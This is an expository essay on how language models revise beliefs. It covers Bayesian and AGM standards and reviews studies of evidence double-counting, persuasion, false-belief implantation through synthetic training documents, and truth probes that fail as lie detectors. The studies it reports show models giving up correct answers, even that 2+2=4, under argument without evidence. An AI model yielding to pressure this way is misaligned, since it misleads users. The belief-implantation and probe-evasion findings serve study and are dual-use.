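P(N | E) / P(F | E) = [P(N) / P(F)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | F)].

The first bracket is the odds before reading the text. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the text would be if N were true than if F were.

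Suppose the model starts out 90 percent sure of fishing, so the odds on the professions are 1 to 9, and the passage about IT workers is four times as likely to exist if professionals outnumber fishermen. The odds become 4 to 9, which gives the professions a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The model should now be much less sure of fishing, but it should still answer "fishing".

| Read after the first passage | Likelihood ratio | Odds on the professions | Probability |
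|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| A copy of the passage | 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| A rationale that someone would have written for either answer | 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| A rationale with an independent fact | 3 | 12 to 9 | 0.57 |

A copied passage adds no evidence, because anyone can repeat a passage whether or not it is true. A rationale written to order adds none either, since GPT-4o could have written one for fishing just as readily. But if the rationale reported an independent fact, such as the closure of the village's fish market, and this was three times as likely in a village of professionals as in a fishing village, the model should switch its answer.

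The ratio of 1 applies only if the reader knows how the rationale was produced, and the models in the central experiment did not have that information. Many confident paragraphs about a village's economy come from people who know something about it, so a model could reasonably treat the rationale as weak evidence. The original passages also came from real sources. A model with 90 percent confidence in its answer should switch once the total ratio in favour of another answer exceeds 9, which is not an absurd weight to give an encyclopaedia. The switches that Sun and colleagues recorded are therefore not irrational in themselves.

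### Why a rationale can deserve some weight anyway

Bayes' rule in this form describes a reasoner that has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, which no real reasoner has done. A model may have learned that schooling has spread in Tamil Nadu, that educated people often leave fishing, and that there are cities near Kodimunai, without connecting these facts. An argument that connects them can justify a change of answer even though it contains no new fact, just as a mathematician can learn from a proof something that already followed from the axioms.

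A rationale can also weaken the evidence for the old answer. Suppose the model started at even odds and moved to 9 to 1 in favour of fishing only because of older texts that describe a fishing village. According to the rationale, such texts would be common even if the village had since changed. If the model had not allowed for this, it might reduce the weight of the texts to 3 to 1 in favour of fishing. The odds on the professions are then 1 to 3 before the passage and 4 to 3 after it, which again gives a probability of 0.57. This correction is legitimate only if the model had not already allowed for out-of-date texts.

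The added detail also makes the story less probable. The rationale gives three causes for the shift to professional work. If each cause had a probability of 0.8 given that the professions lead, and they were independent, all three would hold with a probability of about 0.51. The whole story would have a probability of about 0.16, roughly half the 0.31 for the bare claim that the professions lead. The bare claim stays at 0.31 because the professions might lead for some other reason. It would be a mistake to raise that probability because the detailed story is easier to picture.

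### Whether models count the same evidence twice

The best current models can do this sort of calculation almost perfectly when the prompt gives them the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared errors and stated this in the prompt, so they could compare each answer with the exact correct probability.

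At one intermediate level of shared error, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them that weight. When the reports shared all their errors, three were worth one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as about 2.9. Starting from even odds, that would take it to a probability of about 0.86, when the right answer is 0.65. GPT-6 Luna instead moved too little from its starting point. Shao and colleagues let Opus and Sol reason before answering but turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

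Telling models to count each source once made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, so it is not a general remedy. Medical research has a similar problem with partial overlap. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes an exact repeat of a result, another publication from the same trial, and a result from a separate trial. Only a result from a separate trial adds a study, and it corroborates a claim only if it concerns the same kind of patients and treatment and agrees with the claim.

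Ordinary text rarely states how far its sources overlap. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, either in one news report or in three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three. Phi4's acceptance rate rose from 21 to 90 percent. Adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for either model.

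Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the note. When it could answer "unsure", it accepted 11 percent of the claims after one report and 59 percent after three copies, but none once it had read the note. But it always accepted a claim after three differently worded reports. The Kodimunai rationale restates the passage's answer several times in different words, so a model that discounts exact copies might still treat these restatements as confirmation.

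Models can also change their answers too much because they give too little weight to their earlier preferences. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answer probabilities before and after they receive outside evidence. Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the earlier log odds, which keep their full weight. On arithmetic problems, all nine models gave their earlier preference only 20 to 65 percent of its full weight. They kept more of it when the evidence was a user's statement than when it was a tool's output, which shows at least some sensitivity to the source.

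For Kodimunai, a weight of 50 percent would turn starting odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 3, and the passage alone would then take the model to a probability of 0.57. A model that learned of the fish market's closure would reach the same figure, as would one that rightly discounted its older texts. The three models can't be told apart by a final answer of "IT and medicine", although only the first has made a mistake.

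How much a model should change its answer also depends on what it has already learned. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence multiplied the odds on the correct verdict by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning, but by only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 may update too little, or training may already have taught it much of what the evidence showed.

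### Giving up no more than necessary

Bayes' rule concerns degrees of confidence. In an older tradition, belief is all or nothing, and the question is which beliefs a person should give up when a new one contradicts them. The standard theory in this tradition is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Under AGM, someone who accepts a new claim should end up with consistent beliefs and give up no more of the old ones than consistency requires.

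The original Kodimunai sentence is compatible with the belief that fishing is the most common occupation, so the minimal change under AGM is to add the new claim and keep the old one. A model that drops "fishing" after reading the sentence has revised more than AGM requires, unless it takes the sentence to imply that the professions are more common than fishing.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) takes a related test from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who ties belief to stability. On his account, a belief should remain probable after any evidence compatible with all of the person's beliefs, including that one. If a model gives up the answer "fishing" because of compatible evidence, it may never have believed that answer in this sense, or it may not have revised by Bayes' rule. The paper also warns against treating every changed answer as irrational.

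*AGM-Bench* tests seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial problems built around AGM's rules. The models nearly always accepted the new information and stayed consistent. But they often changed more than necessary and gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Over successive revisions, they also kept claims that had already been withdrawn. AGM assumes that the new claim deserves belief, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show that the models can judge whether a claim does deserve it, which is the question with the Kodimunai passage.

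Consistency also doesn't determine which belief to give up. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, drew on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of knowledge as a web, in which people protect central beliefs and adjust those at the edge. They gave models observations that contradicted basic science, such as a kidney outside the abdomen. When asked for the best explanation, GPT models chose one that protected the general fact in about 80 percent of cases. When asked which statement to revise, the models usually gave up the general fact. GPT-4, for example, chose to revise the claim that kidneys are in the abdomen rather than reject the observation. The second question used awkward double negatives, which may explain part of the reversal, but a model with a settled view of which beliefs are central should treat them as central however the question is worded.

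### Why the standard is hard to apply

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve difficulties in applying rational belief revision to language models. The paper is about changes to a model's weights, but several of the difficulties apply equally to prompts.

The right conclusion depends on a model's background beliefs. A model that has learned that neighbouring fishing villages have become commuter towns should find the rationale more convincing than one that hasn't. Two models can therefore respond differently to the same text and both be rational. To judge whether a model's response is rational, researchers would need to know what else it believes.

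New information also often leaves several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If fishing no longer leads in Kodimunai, the leading occupation could be farming or trade. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by offering four options, but a model that is unsure which occupation has replaced fishing cannot express that uncertainty well by choosing one.

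The correct probabilities may be unclear even when the possibilities are clear. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but experts might disagree about how much. The ratios of 4 and 3 in the village example are equally uncertain in practice, and nobody has measured them.

A bare claim also lacks the context a person would use to judge it, such as who is making it and why. Developers want models to accept corrections from people they trust and resist falsehoods from people they don't, so a model may need to accept a sentence from one person and reject the same sentence from another.

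A language model might simulate the many people who wrote its training text and have no single set of beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues thought that training models to give truthful answers might give them beliefs of their own, but nobody knew to what extent. A model can also express uncertainty in two ways, through the probability it assigns to an answer and through its words. For example, it could have an 80 percent chance of writing "fishing", or be certain to write "fishing, I am 80 percent sure". A study that measures only one could miss a revision in the other.

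To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on invented sentences with known statistical connections, such as between where someone studied and their likely occupation. They then edited individual facts in the model and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian model trained on the same data. The two models' probabilities consistently diverged. However, this tested only one way of changing weights, and a model could do better when it reads new information in a prompt.

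### When new evidence weakens an answer

Another way to get a clear standard is to invent the subject matter. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about made-up things with made-up names, so that no model can rely on what it learned in training. The problems involve rules with exceptions. For instance, birds normally fly, so a person told that Tweety is a bird may conclude that it flies, but should withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

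After each new fact, the model answered whether the conclusion still held. In a third of the conversations, those built on chains of general rules, it also answered whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or left it alone. Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases in which the model had just answered "yes", and measured confirmation bias as

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts.

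In the conversations built on general rules, the gap was 0.08 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.94 for GPT-5.1, which changed its "yes" in only 3.5 percent of the cases where it should have. The gap was also close to zero for Qwen3-32B when it could reason at length, but 0.67 when it couldn't. A Gemma model's gap rose from near zero to 0.26 when Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions.

Some models recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion but usually kept their answers. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet changed its answer after only 20.3 percent of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 percent. A weakened belief can still be more likely true than false, as "fishing" is at 0.69, so keeping an answer isn't always inconsistent with recognising the weakening. In these problems, though, the stated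 rules determined that the answer was no longer "yes".

Recognising a reason may therefore be a different skill from using it, and two other papers also suggest this. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources and then swapped the sources' records of past accuracy. GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source and always switched to that source's answer. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with mixed evidence, its list included opposing evidence in 23 of 33 cases. GPT-5.6 Terra's list did so in 18 of 27 such cases.

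Sun and colleagues had a model confirm that each rationale was plausible and explained the conflict. A model could confirm this truthfully and then change its answer for some other reason, or not change it at all, so its confirmation doesn't establish that the rationale affected its answer.

The bias gap could come from a model repeating its previous answer, which is a simpler explanation than biased weighing of evidence. A model that always repeated its last "yes" would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, giving a gap of 1, and GPT-5.1's result is close to that. Working out that an exception applies also takes more reasoning than repeating an answer, which may be why extended reasoning nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-32B.

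The same model could be too quick to adopt an answer it is given and too slow to infer one from evidence. This could explain why DERELAB seems to conflict with the central experiment, in which models gave up their prior answers too easily. The Kodimunai passage gives the model a new answer, whereas a DERELAB update gives it a fact from which it has to work out the new answer. In DERELAB, the model has also just stated its old answer in the conversation, and Jeripity Venkata found that models switched less often in that situation.

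### Updating, staying put and ignoring noise

Responding rationally to evidence also means keeping a belief when new evidence gives no reason to change it. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called BeliefTrack that tests this separately from updating. In one of its two games, the model has a list of possible rules for a sequence of three numbers, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10". It sees examples labelled yes or no, and after each one it must list every rule that still fits. For instance, if 3, 8, 1 is labelled "no", the sum rule is eliminated, because the numbers add up to 12.

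One test adds examples that rule nothing out, so the list should stay the same. This is close to the repetition control because the added examples give the model no new information. A second test corrects an earlier example, so the list should change. A third adds irrelevant pressure, such as an authority figure endorsing a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of number-game cases each model failed before and after Xu and colleagues trained it with rewards for accurate lists.

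| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | After training | Qwen3.5-9B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put after redundant evidence | 99 | 0 | 47 | 6 |
| Update after a correction | 98 | 2 | 60 | 8 |
| Ignore irrelevant pressure | 97 | 20 | 84 | 19 |

A model failed a case if it erred in any of three attempts, so one that erred in about 19 percent of attempts would fail 47 percent of cases if its errors were independent. Even allowing for this strict scoring, redundant evidence clearly impaired both models, and longer runs of it impaired them more. Qwen2.5-7B, which was also in the central experiment, did so badly on all three tests that its response to a rationale is poor evidence that it weighs the rationale carefully. Its failures may partly reflect difficulty with the game itself.

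Written instructions on how to track the evidence helped inconsistently and sometimes made things worse. Training worked much better, and it improved resistance to pressure even though the training examples contained no pressure. This suggests that models can learn to respond properly to evidence, and that results from one model may not hold for another with different training.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) uses a single score to measure whether models update on evidence and stay put without it. Models followed simulated users over 10 to 50 conversations and estimated each user's opinions after each conversation. In some conversations the user met new evidence, while in others there was only conversational pressure. The score, called the Evidence Sensitivity Index, is the share of evidence conversations after which the model's estimate changed noticeably, minus the same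 share for pressure conversations. Scores ranged from +0.14 for the small LLaMA-3 8B to +0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to earlier conversations.

These scores describe how models track a user's beliefs, not their own, and the models are old. The subtraction is still useful for studying rationales, because it separates sensitivity to evidence from a general readiness to change. But the index counts any large change, including one in the wrong direction. A model that responds to 63 percent of evidence and no pressure also gets the same score, +0.63, as one that responds to all evidence and 37 percent of pressure.

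### What a reason-responsive model would do

A better measure would record the model's probability for each answer and compare the change in its odds with the strength of the evidence. A reason-responsive model would stay at 0.31 after reading a copy of the Kodimunai passage, or a rationale identified as written to order, unless the rationale made a connection the model had missed. News that the fish market had closed would triple its odds, whatever they were before, and an equally strong fact in favour of fishing would bring them back down. Rewording the news or having a second newspaper reprint it would not change the odds further.

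Sun and colleagues did not measure this, because they recorded only which option a model chose. A rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.49 would look like no change, but a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would count as a switch. Palta and colleagues came closer by recording ratings after rationales for both sides, and Cai and colleagues separated better judgment from a greater readiness to agree. Neither group had an exact figure for how far each explanation should have moved a model. Shao and colleagues did, but their models read numerical reports rather than explanations.

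Researchers could combine these approaches without inventing a village by asking a model, in separate conversations, how likely the fish market would be to close if most residents fished and if most were professionals. The ratio of the two probabilities predicts how much the closure should change the model's confidence about which group is the majority. If a rationale that mentions the closure changed the model's confidence by about that much, and the same rationale without it had very little effect, the model would be responding to the reason consistently with its own estimates. A model that badly misjudged how villages change would still pass this test and reach the wrong answer.

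## Whether the change spreads to other questions and survives challenge

A model could change its confidence about Kodimunai by exactly the right amount and change nothing else. It would answer "IT and medicine" when asked for the most common occupation, but when asked what a month of storms would do to the village, it would describe most families losing their income because no boats could go out. A person who had revised the belief would avoid this contradiction and would defend the new answer somewhat if a friend objected to it. Sun and colleagues did not test whether models do either.

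### How long a prompted change can last

A revised belief should also last, but a rationale doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the prompt. This is also true of chatbots that remember earlier conversations, because their software saves notes and adds them to later prompts.

Researchers can test persistence in two ways. They can keep the passage in the conversation and see whether the new answer survives later questions and objections, or they can train the model on the claim and question it without the passage in the prompt. Only the first method tests a rationale as Sun and colleagues used it.

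A claim can also survive training without good reason. *Layer of Truth* (2025) repeatedly exposed models to false but confident statements during continued training, and found that even a small amount of exposure could persistently shift how the models internally represented well-established facts.

### Three ways to put a false claim into a model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prompts with training. It measured *belief depth*, which is how far a claim put into a model behaves like knowledge from its original training. This covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (*generality*), whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and argument (*robustness*), and whether its *internal representation* of the claim resembles its representation of true statements.

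They used 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Five were subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Five concerned events before the model's training cutoff, such as Kansas voters approving a 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections, which they rejected. The last five concerned events after the cutoff, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The Kodimunai claim is most like the Kansas one, since it conflicts with what a model learned but not with anything basic about the world.

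Slocum and colleagues put each claim into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in three ways:

- *A persuasive prompt.* Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers kept the most effective one. A system prompt is a set of instructions that precedes a conversation and stays in the model's input throughout.
- *A direct edit.* A method called AlphaEdit altered selected weights to link a subject to a new answer, for example cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F.
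- *Training on synthetic documents.* The model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Claims that spread but did not hold

To test whether a false claim generalized, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that it would affect only indirectly. A model with the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A separate model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded replies that did not clearly fit either.

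Both the prompted models and the document-trained models used the claims in these tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. The edited models mostly did not. The paper shows these rates in charts, without exact figures. So a prompt can make a claim spread several steps beyond the question it answers, without changing the weights.

The prompted models did much worse than the document-trained models when challenged. In one test, the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. The document-trained models kept most claims, except some egregious ones, while the prompted models often gave theirs up.

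On the Kansas claim, a prompted model reversed its answer completely. It first said that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. The researchers then told it that this answer came from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the answer. The model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59 percent against, so it had kept its original knowledge of the result in detail while giving the new answer. A document-trained model asked the same question couldn't find the error.

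Slocum and colleagues concluded that the prompts had not changed the models' underlying beliefs. The evidence is good but not decisive, because some of the challenges told the model which source to use. Telling a model to answer from what it actually believes works much like the memory task. A prompted model can comply by ignoring the prompt and giving its old answer, which is still intact, whereas training may have weakened the old answer itself. In the debates, the opponent offered arguments instead of such instructions, but the results were less clear. In the published Kansas debate, the prompted model ended by calling its own account problematic but never said that the amendment had failed.

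A further comparison supports their conclusion. A model told to *pretend* that a claim was true did well on direct questions but poorly once told to scrutinise its reasoning, and the persuaded models showed the same pattern. One would expect this if a persuasive prompt leads a model to accept a claim for the length of a conversation without believing it, although two models can behave alike for different reasons.

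### What the probes found

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary facts and applied them to the 24 claims. If prompted models were only reciting the prompt, the probes should have classified the claims as false. Instead, Slocum and colleagues reported in their summary that both prompting and document training caused the probes to misclassify claims. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

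The paper's introduction nevertheless describes prompted claims as internally distinct from genuine knowledge, but only a stricter test supports that description. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed some document-trained claims about recent events, including all five from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it.

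Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. One of their probes seemed to respond partly to surprise, because the synthetic documents described their claims as unexpected more often than ordinary web pages do.

The standard probes are therefore more informative about rationales. They suggest that a prompt can change both how a model represents a claim and what it writes. But the change in representation is easy to undo. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probes marked prompted claims as true much less often. The drop was smaller for document-trained claims.

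### Explanations in the training documents

Slocum and colleagues based each set of training documents on a detailed account of a world in which a particular claim was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. One claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its account included an invented discoverer, a study of 14 million trades, and brain scans to explain why such prices "feel right". This account is far more detailed than the Kodimunai rationale, but it has the same purpose of making an unlikely claim understandable.

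The researchers can't tell how much of these documents' success came from the explanations and how much came from training on 40,000 texts that assert the claim, because they didn't train a model on similar documents with the reasons removed.

Their appendix shows which features of the documents mattered. They had Claude revise a flawed set in different ways. Making the documents more consistent with the underlying account and having them state its contents more directly helped considerably, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Even a notice at the top stating that the document was false weakened only the egregious claims. A careful reader would give such a notice great weight, so a claim can count as deep by these tests without the model having evaluated the evidence for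 it.

A claim spread further when the training documents were more varied. The researchers compared 40,000 diverse documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single account. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect consequences and estimates. A rationale could similarly make a claim spread further than the repetition control does, though a single paragraph in a prompt may not work like thousands of documents in training.

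The study pasted the whole explanatory account into the system prompt, which was the closest it came to testing a rationale. This worked worse than the persuasive prompts on every measure shown. However, the comparison was uneven, because the persuasive prompt was the best of 20 attempts and the account had only one. The persuasive prompts may also have contained explanations.

The account had the least influence as a system prompt and the most when it seemed to come from a web search. A search result supporting a false claim strongly influenced a model that had never been trained on the claim. A search result giving the true account undid much of the document training, even though the same trained models had mostly kept their position in debate. So if a model gives up the answer "fishing" after reading a detailed passage, that answer may still have reflected a belief as deeply held as any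 that models have.

### Combining a new premise with old knowledge

To work out what professional jobs would mean for Kodimunai, a model has to combine the passage with other things it knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this skill. For example, to say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France while keeping the fact that the tower is in Paris.

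Their main test of commercial models used yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both now several releases old, scored between 90 and 100 percent when the premise agreed with what they had learned, and between 60 and 75 percent when it added something new. In one example of new information, the premise was that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, they scored close to 50 percent, about the same as guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its score to about 90 percent on new information but barely helped with contradictions.

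Yamin and colleagues describe the models' answers as moving back and forth between the premise and stored knowledge. A score near 50 percent doesn't mean that the models always ignored the premise, because a model that did so would score zero if the premise reversed the right answer every time. Some questions were also debatable. In one, the premise is that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, and the model has to say whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth.

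This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' study, in which prompted models carried false claims through several steps. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts. Yamin and colleagues supplied only a premise, while the accounts behind Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts described causes and consequences. An explanation may help a claim spread by giving the model more to reason from. It may also state some of the consequences, leaving the model less to work out. A fair test of spread should therefore ask about consequences that the explanation doesn't mention.

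### Pressure during a conversation

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether models keep their original answers after up to four persuasive messages. The 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether posts contained hate speech. The messages repeated the wrong answer or supported it with invented evidence, claims of authority or emotional appeals.

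After each message, the researchers ran what they call an implicit belief check. They asked the original question separately, required a bare "yes" or "no", and read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to the two words. They left this question and its answer out of the rest of the conversation.

The persuasive messages must have stayed in the prompt during the check, although the word "implicit" could suggest otherwise and the paper's description of the check as "independent" is ambiguous. Without the messages, a model with fixed weights would have received the same question as at the start and had no reason to answer it differently. The check removes the influence of the model's own earlier check answers, so a model can't stay wrong just by repeating them. It shows that an answer changed during a conversation, but doesn't test whether the change would last after the conversation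 ends.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model did *not* switch from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the four kinds of message.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
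| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

These figures make weaker models look somewhat more resistant than they were, because a question a model got wrong from the start counts as one where it didn't switch. Huang and colleagues also chose the questions based on GPT-4o's confidence, so the other models may have had no firm answer to some of them.

Even so, the models clearly differed in how easily they changed their answers, and a simple instruction made a large difference to some of them. On a smaller set of questions, telling GPT-4o-mini to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised its resistance from 60 to 95 percent. Mistral-7B's resistance rose from 36 to 72 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 39 to 42 percent. If one sentence can prevent most of GPT-4o-mini's switches, many of them probably reflected what it treated as the appropriate response to the user rather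 than a changed belief about the facts.

### Whether any prior answer is firm

We can't reasonably expect a model's revised belief to withstand more pressure than the beliefs it already had. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested five claims that models should hold about as firmly as any: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The researchers argued against these claims in long conversations with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

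The arguments contained no evidence about the claims. Some appealed to friendship, asking the model to trust the user over its training data. Others argued that a model only repeats patterns from its training and so can't know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. Every model eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment on each topic. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship and gave way only after longer philosophical arguments.

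This shows that the models could give way, but not how often they did. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so at least once. They also adapted their arguments to overcome resistance, and didn't test less important claims for comparison. It is also unclear how long the reversals lasted. According to the text, each run stopped at the first reversal, but according to a figure caption, all runs continued for 20 turns and a model could return to its original answer.

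The study still matters for rationales. If pressure without evidence can make a model abandon simple arithmetic, then abandoning "fishing" after a rationale is weak evidence that the reasons convinced it. Similarly, a model that later abandoned "IT and medicine" under pressure might have believed it as much as it believes anything. It is more useful to compare how well the new answer survives pressure with how well the old one would have.

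Spread to other questions isn't enough to show that a model has revised its belief. In one of the conversations, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then explained horizons, disappearing ships, and day and night on a flat Earth. Sokol and colleagues note that a model that was only supposing the Earth was flat could give the same explanations.

### Tests for the Kodimunai rationale

Good questions about the village would depend on how most people earn a living without asking about it directly. They should also avoid schools and nearby cities, which the rationale mentions. These three would work:

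| Question | If most residents fish | If most do professional work |
|---|---|---|
| A storm keeps every boat ashore for a month. What share of households lose their main income? | Most | A minority |
| A nurse can hold one clinic each weekday. What time would suit the most working adults? | After the boats return | After office hours |
| The village has 1,000 working adults. How many of them would a free net-repair service help? | More than 500 | Far fewer |

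Researchers would ask each question in a separate conversation, with no passage, the plain passage, the repeated passage or the rationale in the prompt. If the rationale changed a model's direct answer but not its answers to these questions, the change would be limited to the wording of one reply. The two numerical questions could also reveal a blend, such as a village where fishing and office work each support about half the households.

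The challenge should target the reasons. After the model has answered, the user could add that the better schools and the links to the city date only from last year. This isn't direct evidence of what residents do now, but it means that these changes can't have caused a long shift away from fishing. A model that had relied on the explanation should become less sure of its answer, the professions. A model that had read only the repeated sentence has lost no support for its answer and should change much less. If both models changed equally, or neither did, the new answer probably didn't depend on the reasons. A plain "Are you sure?" in a separate run would show how much of any change came from pressure alone.

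Sun and colleagues did not run tests of this kind on their reconciling rationales, and neither did the groups that studied spread and persuasion. The closest result comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put an explanatory account in a system prompt but did not compare it with an equally long version that gave no reasons.

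## What the model's activations and stated reasoning show

Two models could answer every question about Kodimunai the same way, even if only one of them internally represents the passage's claim as false while repeating it. Because answers alone can't reveal this difference, researchers have also studied the activity inside a model as it reads and answers, and the reasoning it writes before it answers.

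### How a probe works

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. To build a probe of the kind that Slocum and colleagues used, researchers show the model many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the same sentence with "South Africa". They save the activations from one layer and look for weights that give the true statements high scores and the false ones low scores. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

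s = w · h + b.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. Researchers could score a new statement, such as "Most people in Kodimunai fish", with and without the rationale in the prompt.

This procedure does not guarantee that the direction represents truth. The direction captures whatever separates the examples, and in a chatbot the true answer is usually also the likely answer and the one that follows instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated these properties in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test they asked Llama 3.3 70B for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong format, with "[11]", a wrong answer in the requested format. A probe trained on simple facts ranked the wrong answer higher in about 90 percent of comparisons,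 and all but one of the other earlier probes also did worse than chance.

The same problem could affect a study of rationales. On the context task, "IT and medicine" is the answer the instructions call for, so a probe that tracks compliance would score it highly whether or not the model represented it as true.

### A conversation that reversed the readings

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran into this problem and tried to correct for it in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They wrote general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and questions about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled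 in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. They fitted a probe to 90 percent of the general questions and used the rest to check it.

The probe worked until a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two example exchanges, the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Gemma presumably still encoded the fact that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, so the probe had probably found something closer to "the answer expected here" than to factuality. Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training examples, with the true answers still labelled as factual, so that the new probe had to find a direction that distinguished true from false answers even under the opposite-day instruction.

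They summarised its readings as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the right and wrong answers, then

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong answer scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the probe now rates the wrong answer as the factual one.

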